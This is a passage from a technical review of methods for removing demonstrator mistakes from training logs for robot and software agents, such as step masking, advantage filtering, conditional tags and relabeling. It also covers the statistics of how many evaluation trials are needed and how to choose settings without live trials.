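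Many of the rejected steps were probably slow rather than wrong, because the grader also lowered a step's score if it could propose a better action. Another judge, in *ComputerSD* (2026), rejected 59.9% of the steps in a log where 43.4% of the runs succeeded. Careful people presumably take fewer bad steps than these agents, so the same filter would have less to remove from a human log.

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, studied logs with fewer errors. They trained a model on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs of an agent that fixes software bugs, masking the steps that Claude 4 Sonnet marked as harmful.

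| Training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| All steps of all runs | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
| Successful runs, and failed runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| All runs, with harmful steps masked in both kinds | 29.4% |

Masking made the failed runs useful even though the judge was not very accurate. On 444 human-labeled steps, the judge flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful.

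Masking steps in the successful runs as well lowered the result by 2.8 percentage points. False alarms are a possible cause, since errors are rarer in those runs and a larger share of the marked steps may have been fine. But the judge marked only 4.1% of their steps, which seems too few to explain a drop that large. Chance may account for part of it, since retraining the same model with a different random seed changed the result by 1.1 points on average. In a human log where nearly every attempt succeeds, it would be sensible to check by hand how many of the marked steps are real mistakes before masking them.

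Several agent projects from 2026 mask steps in this way. When an agent repeats an action several times in a row, *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) removes those actions from the training targets but leaves them in the history. It also keeps a run only if a model judges every part of the task complete. The model's judgments agreed with people's on 94% of 320 runs. *ANCHOR* (2026) masks misclicks and needless waits but keeps the corrections that follow.

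### DigiRL

A step filter can also use estimated advantages instead of a model's judgment. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) started with an agent cloned from Android in the Wild, a large set of human phone recordings. It then let the agent make its own attempts, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each one succeeded, and trained the agent on those attempts. It applied the step filter to these attempts, not to the human recordings.

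DigiRL estimates the advantage of step $h$ in an attempt of at most $H$ steps as

$$A_h = \lambda^{H-h} r + \left(1 - \lambda^{H-h} r\right)\left(V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h)\right)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $V$ is the predicted chance of success, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. (The formula leaves out rewards during the attempt, which are zero.) The policy trains only on steps with an advantage above $1/H$.

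Early steps pass only if they raise the predicted chance of success, while late steps in a successful attempt get most of their credit from the outcome. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $H = 10$, for example, the eighth step of a successful attempt passes unless it lowers the predicted chance by 20 percentage points or more. A mistake just before a successful end would therefore often stay in the training data.

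The table gives success rates in percent on new tasks.

| Method | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of the human recordings | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| Filtered BC on a fixed log of attempts | 50.7 | 45.8 |
| DigiRL on a fixed log of attempts | 62.8 | 45.8 |
| Filtered BC with new attempts during training | 61.5 | 57.8 |
| DigiRL with new attempts during training | 71.9 | 67.2 |

On a fixed log, the evidence for the advantage filter is mixed. DigiRL did better than filtered BC on one set of new tasks and equally well on the other, but it did worse on both sets of training tasks (46.9% against 51.7%, and 39.3% against 44.7%). When the agent kept making new attempts, DigiRL did better on all four sets. In that setting it also favored successes on tasks that were difficult for the agent, so the gain can't be attributed to the step filter alone. Dropping steps worked about as well as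 AWR's exponential weights with a carefully tuned temperature.

Switching from the human recordings to the agent's own successful attempts produced the largest improvement. Bai and colleagues found that training on these attempts most consistently reduced failures to recover from a mistake. In one case, the cloned agent turned on voice input by accident and never managed to leave that screen. Removing bad steps from the human log wouldn't have fixed this, because the agent needed an example of how to do so.

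Phone and web recordings also go out of date. An agent trained on attempts from the first days of June gradually got worse in tests the following week, because websites and apps had changed. Continued training prevented the decline. An action that was correct when recorded can therefore fail today, and a filter based on the recorded outcome would still keep it.

### Tags on text that people wrote

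Language models learn from logs of human behavior too, in the form of text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared several ways of using a quality score on such logs. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, to avoid offensive language, personal information such as phone numbers, and violations of a style guide for Python code. Automatic scorers rated each sentence or line. The methods used the scores as follows:

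- Filtering dropped documents with a low average score.
- Conditional training put a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line, and the model wrote with the marker set to "good".
- Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of low-scoring text.
- Reward-weighted regression and AWR gave higher-scoring text more weight.

Conditional training best balanced avoiding unwanted text with keeping the model's abilities overall. It reduced the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, and did best on code style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. The two weighting methods barely reduced unwanted text. Park and colleagues' explanation for AWR's weakness on robots may apply here too, since a sentence's exact context rarely occurs twice.

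The comparison between tags and filtering is not quite even, because the tags applied to sentences or lines, while the filter removed whole documents. One insult could lower a long document's average score enough for the filter to remove it. Conditional training also worked much better with a tag for each sentence or line than with one for each document, so some of its advantage over filtering may come from the finer labels.

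The score for personal information fell to 0.0013 when the tags were present throughout training, compared with 0.0018 when they were added only for the second half. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) likewise found a benefit from starting safety training at the beginning or a fifth of the way through.

Most of the unwanted text in these experiments was not a demonstrator mistake. People who write insults usually mean them, and programmers may have reasons to ignore a style guide. The scores reflect what the developers want from the model, so the results show how well tags control a labeled behavior, whether or not the writer considered it a mistake.

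### Tagging bad text or removing it

Some later work supports keeping bad text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Before steering, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more 4chan text became less toxic than the others, up to a point. This is probably because they had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made steering more effective.

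Tags can help even if nobody has rated the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used each document's web address as the tag. Giving the model Wikipedia's address at run time made its writing less toxic, and the effect was stronger than in a model trained without addresses. This resembles asking a robot policy to act like a particular skilled operator.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) complicates the case for keeping everything. It removed a subject such as medicine from the training text by dropping either whole documents or single tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Dropping tokens made the model easier to control on the removed subject, while dropping documents made it harder. The paper suggests this is because the model learns to distinguish tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't. However, this distinction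 doesn't let developers control several removed subjects separately.

Removing bad data may therefore do less harm than Korbak and colleagues' results suggest, if the filter is fine-grained enough. None of these experiments tested slips that the writer would want to correct, such as a wrong number in a calculation. Tagging or filtering those slips would require a judge with access to the right answer.

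### Failed runs with a tag

Agent developers have tried the same idea with failed runs. Negative-aware training, a method from 2024, adds text to each run that depends on whether the run succeeded. After training, the agent always gets the text for success. One experiment used runs in which GPT-3.5 tried to solve school math problems with a calculator. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama 2 models on four math tests, with and without 10,000 failed runs in the training data.

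| Model size and successful runs | No failures | Failures, untagged | Failures, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2,000 runs | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, 5,000 runs | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| 13 billion parameters, 2,000 runs | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| 13 billion parameters, 5,000 runs | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

The smaller model with few successes gained the most, and untagged failures alone produced nearly all of its gain. A failed solution can contain many correct steps, so a model can still learn from it. The tag added another 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points and mattered most for the larger model with 5,000 successes, where untagged failures made results worse. The tag's wording made little difference, since random strings worked as well as "correct" and "incorrect".

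The quality of the failures also mattered. Adding tagged failures from a weaker model lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 55.9% to 52.7%. By analogy, a person's failed attempt may be worth keeping with a tag only if that person was skilled with the software.

Training a model directly against bad actions seems riskier. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested this on small models that call software tools. Some variants used unlikelihood training, and others used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. On the harder test tasks, the variants trained with bad examples succeeded between 36.6% and 78.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for a control that continued training only on good examples.

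One group of bad examples was meant to discourage adding items to a shopping cart one at a time. With unlikelihood training, success on tasks requiring several items fell from 96% to 30%. In another round, the model learned not to close its tool calls. The training curves looked fine, so the team noticed the problem only when it ran the model on new tasks. Good and bad calls can share most of their text, so lowering the probability of a bad call can easily make a good one less likely too. Masking avoids this because it never directly lowers the probability of an action.

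Engineers can also keep a failed run by changing its goal. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses a language model to identify what a failed run achieved and write a matching instruction. If someone orders a large shirt when the task was to order a medium, the recording becomes a correct demonstration of ordering a large shirt. Human raters accepted 97.1% of the new labels on a set of web tasks. Relabeling works for mistakes about the goal, but a run full of misclicks would remain clumsy under any instruction.

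No published test seems to compare masking with tagging on the same human screen recordings. AgentNet would suit such a test because OpenCUA's reflector already labels each step and writes a reason for every rejection. An engineer could train one model with the rejected steps masked and another with those steps tagged with the reasons, then count how often each model repeats the annotators' errors.

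## Choosing a method and testing whether the mistakes are gone

No published study compares all of these methods on the same human demonstration log, so an engineer has to choose a method based on the properties of their own log, then test whether the mistakes are gone.

### The order of decisions

1. Does any outcome label vary? If every attempt succeeds, completion times, quality ratings or hand-marked mistakes may still differ. Without those, CUPID can rank the demonstrations using the robot's own attempts. If the robot can't run yet, *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) offers a method that needs neither labels nor new attempts. It treats each logged action as one of several similar actions that the person might have meant.
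2. Do the operator's actions mostly decide the outcome? If luck plays a large part, a success flag is safer than a strict cut on a score, and learned average advantages are better still if similar situations recur. If the operators reacted to something the log lacks, the engineer should record it or randomize the choice first.
3. Are there enough good recordings of the whole task? If so, filtered BC is the natural start. If a cut would leave too few, it is better to keep everything and add quality labels.
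4. Do mistakes come with recoveries worth keeping? If so, the labels have to apply to single steps.
5. Can a model estimate the advantage of a step? The way to find out is to test it on marked mistakes that it has not seen. If it misses most of them, people will have to mark the mistakes by hand.

The evidence for these choices is uneven:

| What the log is like | Method to try first | Best evidence |
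|---|---|---|
| Many successes, some failures | Filtered BC | Large gains on two robot-arm tasks, but with software agents' recordings |
| Only successes, and the robot can practice | CUPID | Large gains on three real tasks with deliberately mixed data |
| Successes that contain retries | Dropping or labeling bad steps | ALIGN's wardrobe test, with 50 trials per method |
| Few good recordings in a large mixed log | Quality labels as an input | $\pi_{0.7}$'s laundry test, with a very large model |
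| A few competent recordings with a detailed score | Return-conditioning | One simulated pen-turning task |
| Strong luck, and situations that recur | Learned average advantages | Small examples and simulations, none with human data |

When several rows fit, filtered BC should come first, because it is cheap and any other method has to beat it anyway.

### Comparisons that a claim of improvement needs

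Cleaning that looks harmless can make a policy worse. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes recordings that began with idle frames because the operator was slow to start or the software was still loading. The team removed the frames before the gripper had moved 5 cm or turned 15 degrees. In simulation, this improved policies trained on a single task, but a policy trained on many tasks got worse and more often started a task it hadn't been asked to do.

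Four comparisons help to show where an improvement comes from.

| Comparison | What it rules out | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning on all the data | That plain cloning was already good enough | The new method is no better |
| Cloning on a random subset of the same size | That any smaller set would have done as well | The random subset matches the chosen one |
| Filtered BC at several cuts | That a simple cut gives the same gain | One of the cuts matches the new method |
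| The same policy with its label set to "bad" | That the policy ignores the label | It behaves as it does with "good" |

The plain clone should have the same network, memory and number of training steps as the new method. Otherwise, any difference in results may come from those rather than from the method.

The random subset matters because training on a smaller set for the same number of steps repeats each demonstration more often, which can change the policy by itself. The subset should also have the same mix of starting positions as the filtered set. Agia and colleagues found that choosing demonstrations by plausible measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random.

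If the policies trained on four cuts of the data all succeed 70% of the time and get 30 trials each, the highest measured success rate will be about 79% on average. The engineer should therefore use one set of trials to pick the cut and a new set to measure its success rate.

Switching the label to "bad" is the easiest of the four, since it needs no further training. In the key log, a policy with accurate step labels would succeed 90% of the time with the label set to "good" and 50% with it set to "bad". About 20 trials with each setting would usually reveal a gap that large. If the two settings perform alike, the network has learned to ignore the label, and any improvement came from something else. In ALIGN, Wang and colleagues measured how much the label changed the predicted movement, but they did not run the robot with the label set to "bad". An engineer running that test should use simulation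 or unbreakable objects. Filtered BC has no label to switch, but a policy cloned from the discarded recordings serves the same purpose and should do clearly worse than the filtered one.

### Tests for the mistake itself

A higher success rate doesn't prove that the mistake is gone, because the robot may just have become better at recovering from it. Four tests check for the mistake more directly.

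The first uses held-out recordings with marked errors. For each of its main tasks, ALIGN kept 100 standard recordings, 100 with deliberate retries and 50 with deliberate failures out of all training. Wang and colleagues used these recordings to check the labels, but an engineer can also use them to test a policy. At the moment just before each marked mistake, the engineer samples 20 actions each from the plain clone and the new policy, and counts how many resemble the mistake. If the new policy's count is hardly lower than the clone's, the method has failed. If the new policy also differs from the clone at unmarked moments, it may have lost good behavior as well. Deliberate mistakes may not look like natural ones, so some of the marked errors should come from ordinary recordings.

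Measuring the error rate per step requires watching the robot. In the Toyota trials, evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, some about progress and some about failures such as dropping an apple. The rate must be the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make them, because a robot that never reaches the hook can't push the key in badly and would have a misleadingly low error count.

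Counting errors also saves trials. Filtering the key log by success raises the success rate from 74% to 79%, and detecting that would take more than 1,000 trials per policy. It lowers the rate of pushing straight in from 40% to 27%, which takes about 210. (Both figures allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.)

Human scoring makes small changes in such a count hard to detect. Separate reviewers checked about 27% of the Toyota trials and disagreed with the original evaluators on 2.3% of success judgments and 6.3% of all questions. If a filter reduces dropped objects from 5% of attempts to 3%, disagreements of that size could easily hide the change. Having two people score each video without knowing which policy it shows would help.

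Plotting achieved return against target return shows several ways a return-conditioned policy can fail. Ideally, the two are equal at every point. A drop in achieved return when the target exceeds the best return in the log is the collapse that Nguyen and colleagues studied. A flat line means the policy ignores the target. Luck makes the slope too shallow. In the key log, for example, a target of 0 gives a success rate of 59% and a target of 1 gives 79%.

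Finally, the demonstrators can review a sample of discarded and retained recordings. If they would repeat most of what the method discarded, it is removing intended behavior, and if they find mistakes in what it retained, it is missing some. A small sample can't rule out missed mistakes. Even if they find none in 20 randomly chosen retained recordings, up to 14% of the retained set could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

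The demonstrators should also list the habits they want the robot to keep, such as testing the emergency stop, so that the evaluators can count those too. According to *Physical AI*, 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is above 83.2%, at 95% confidence. So even if the robot tests the emergency stop in all 20 trials, that would not show that it is as reliable as operators who skip the test in one job out of 20.

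### How many trials

Many papers give too little information to judge their success rates. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated the number of trials behind a reported rate.

With $k$ successes in $n$ trials and $\hat{p} = k/n$, the usual choice for small samples is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

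where $z = 1.96$ gives 95% confidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the intervals for ten trials, in which nine successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 60% to 98%.

The next table applies the formula to pairs of policies with 30 trials each. The last column gives the probability, from Fisher's exact test, of a gap at least this large if the two policies were equally good.

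| Success rates | 95% intervals | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 56.7% | 74–97% and 39–73% | 0.7% |
| 83.3% and 53.3% | 66–93% and 36–70% | 2.5% |
| 56.7% and 33.3% | 39–73% and 19–51% | 12% |

The top row compares ALIGN with its best rival at stacking bowls, and the bottom row does the same for hanging a key. The bowl-stacking result is convincing, but the key-hanging result could be luck. The Toyota team warns against reading overlapping intervals as proof that there is no difference, and in the invented middle row the intervals overlap but the test finds a difference. Wang and colleagues used the same starting positions for every policy, so a paired test might detect more, but their published totals don't show which positions each policy failed on.

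To compare true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar{p}$, each policy needs about

$$n = \frac{\left( 1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)} \right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trials, for the same 5% and 80% as before.

| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 80% and 90% | 199 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

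Detecting a ten-point difference in success rate takes 200 to 400 trials per policy, far more than most robot projects run. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 attempts per task when drawing conclusions about a single task. With 100 attempts, a success rate near 50% is still uncertain by about 10 points either way.

Pairing the trials can reduce the number needed. For each starting position, the engineer runs both policies in random order. Only positions where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If that happens in 20% of positions, about 155 pairs are enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. The Toyota team tested policies this way. Its evaluators used an image overlay to put the objects back, and they didn't know which policy was running.

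*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) explains that an ordinary test is valid only for a number of trials fixed in advance. Running 30 trials and adding more if the result is close therefore raises the risk of a false alarm. With a 5% test after each of five equal batches, that risk is about 14%. The paper's method, STEP, allows a test after every pair of trials. The engineer sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of error, and STEP spreads that risk over the possible stopping points. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods of this kind. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to measures such as partial progress, which give more information per trial than success or failure.

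All these calculations assume independent trials. In the benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated robot does one job after another without a reset, so each job depends on the state the last one left behind. Each run, rather than each job, should therefore count as one trial. Errors within one attempt should likewise be counted together, since a bad grasp can cause several later errors.

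Training also adds random variation to the results. The Toyota team trained each policy once and lists this as a limitation. Suppose the success rate varies by 10 points (one standard deviation) between training runs, and the engineer can run 90 trials per method. If success rates are near 60%, training one policy per method gives a standard error of about 16 points for the difference between two methods. Training three policies per method and testing each 30 times reduces it to about 11 points.

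### Choosing settings without live trials

An engineer can't test every combination of cut, temperature and training length on the robot because the trials take too many resources. Prediction error on held-out demonstrations is an unreliable substitute because copying the demonstrators' mistakes lowers it. In the key log, a clone that pushes straight in 40% of the time has an average log loss of 0.67 on new recordings, while a better policy that makes this mistake only 1.2% of the time has a higher loss of 1.77.

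Prediction error can mislead even when the held-out recordings are good. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction error with simulated success for 27 policies. When the policies differed in how much data they had trained on, from 20% to 100% of the set, higher error usually went with higher success (the rank correlation was 0.90, where −1 would be ideal). The same could happen when comparing filter cuts, since each cut changes the amount of data.

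Huang and colleagues measured the error only at the most important moments, such as a grasp or an insertion, and allowed for small differences in timing. A vision-language model identified these moments from the video. For the policies trained on different amounts of data, the correlation changed to −0.70, and the measure ranked the best of them first. Over all 27 policies, the correlation strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87.

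The measure worked less well on two real tasks where different people had recorded the training and validation data. On one, it picked the wrong policy in both kinds of test. Filtering can create a similar mismatch. If a filter keeps mostly one operator's recordings, validation on that operator's work will favor the filter even if it removed no mistakes.

Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, score each predicted action by whether it falls within the range of what successful recordings show in similar situations. An action inside the range gets $p_t = 1$, and one outside gets less. The score of a recording with $T$ steps is

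$$S = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{u=1}^{t} p_u$$

Because of the product, one serious error, such as a dropped object, lowers the credit for everything after it. In one test, Kim and colleagues added noise to a policy either everywhere or only while it was aligning a lid with a box. The average prediction error was about the same in both cases, but noise everywhere lowered success by 4 points and the RACE score by 1.4%, while noise during alignment lowered them by 40 points and 52.7%.

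On eight simulated tasks, RACE ranked the best of 12 saved versions of a policy first in 44% of training runs and in the top five in 95%. That makes it useful for choosing a shortlist, but not for making the final decision. It ranks policies without estimating their success rates, and it works best when its settings are tuned for each task.

The reference recordings also need a check by hand. If 20 of 74 successful recordings show the demonstrator pushing the key straight in, pushing falls within the range of successful behavior, and RACE may not penalize it.

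Methods that learn values offer another score. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of bus control, ranks policies by the average value that their own value models predict. This avoids comparing the policy's actions with a demonstrator's, but a value model that overrates a mistake will also overrate the policy that makes it. It is safer to start by rejecting any setting that still reproduces the marked held-out mistakes. The engineer can then rank the rest with one of these scores and run robot trials only on the best few.
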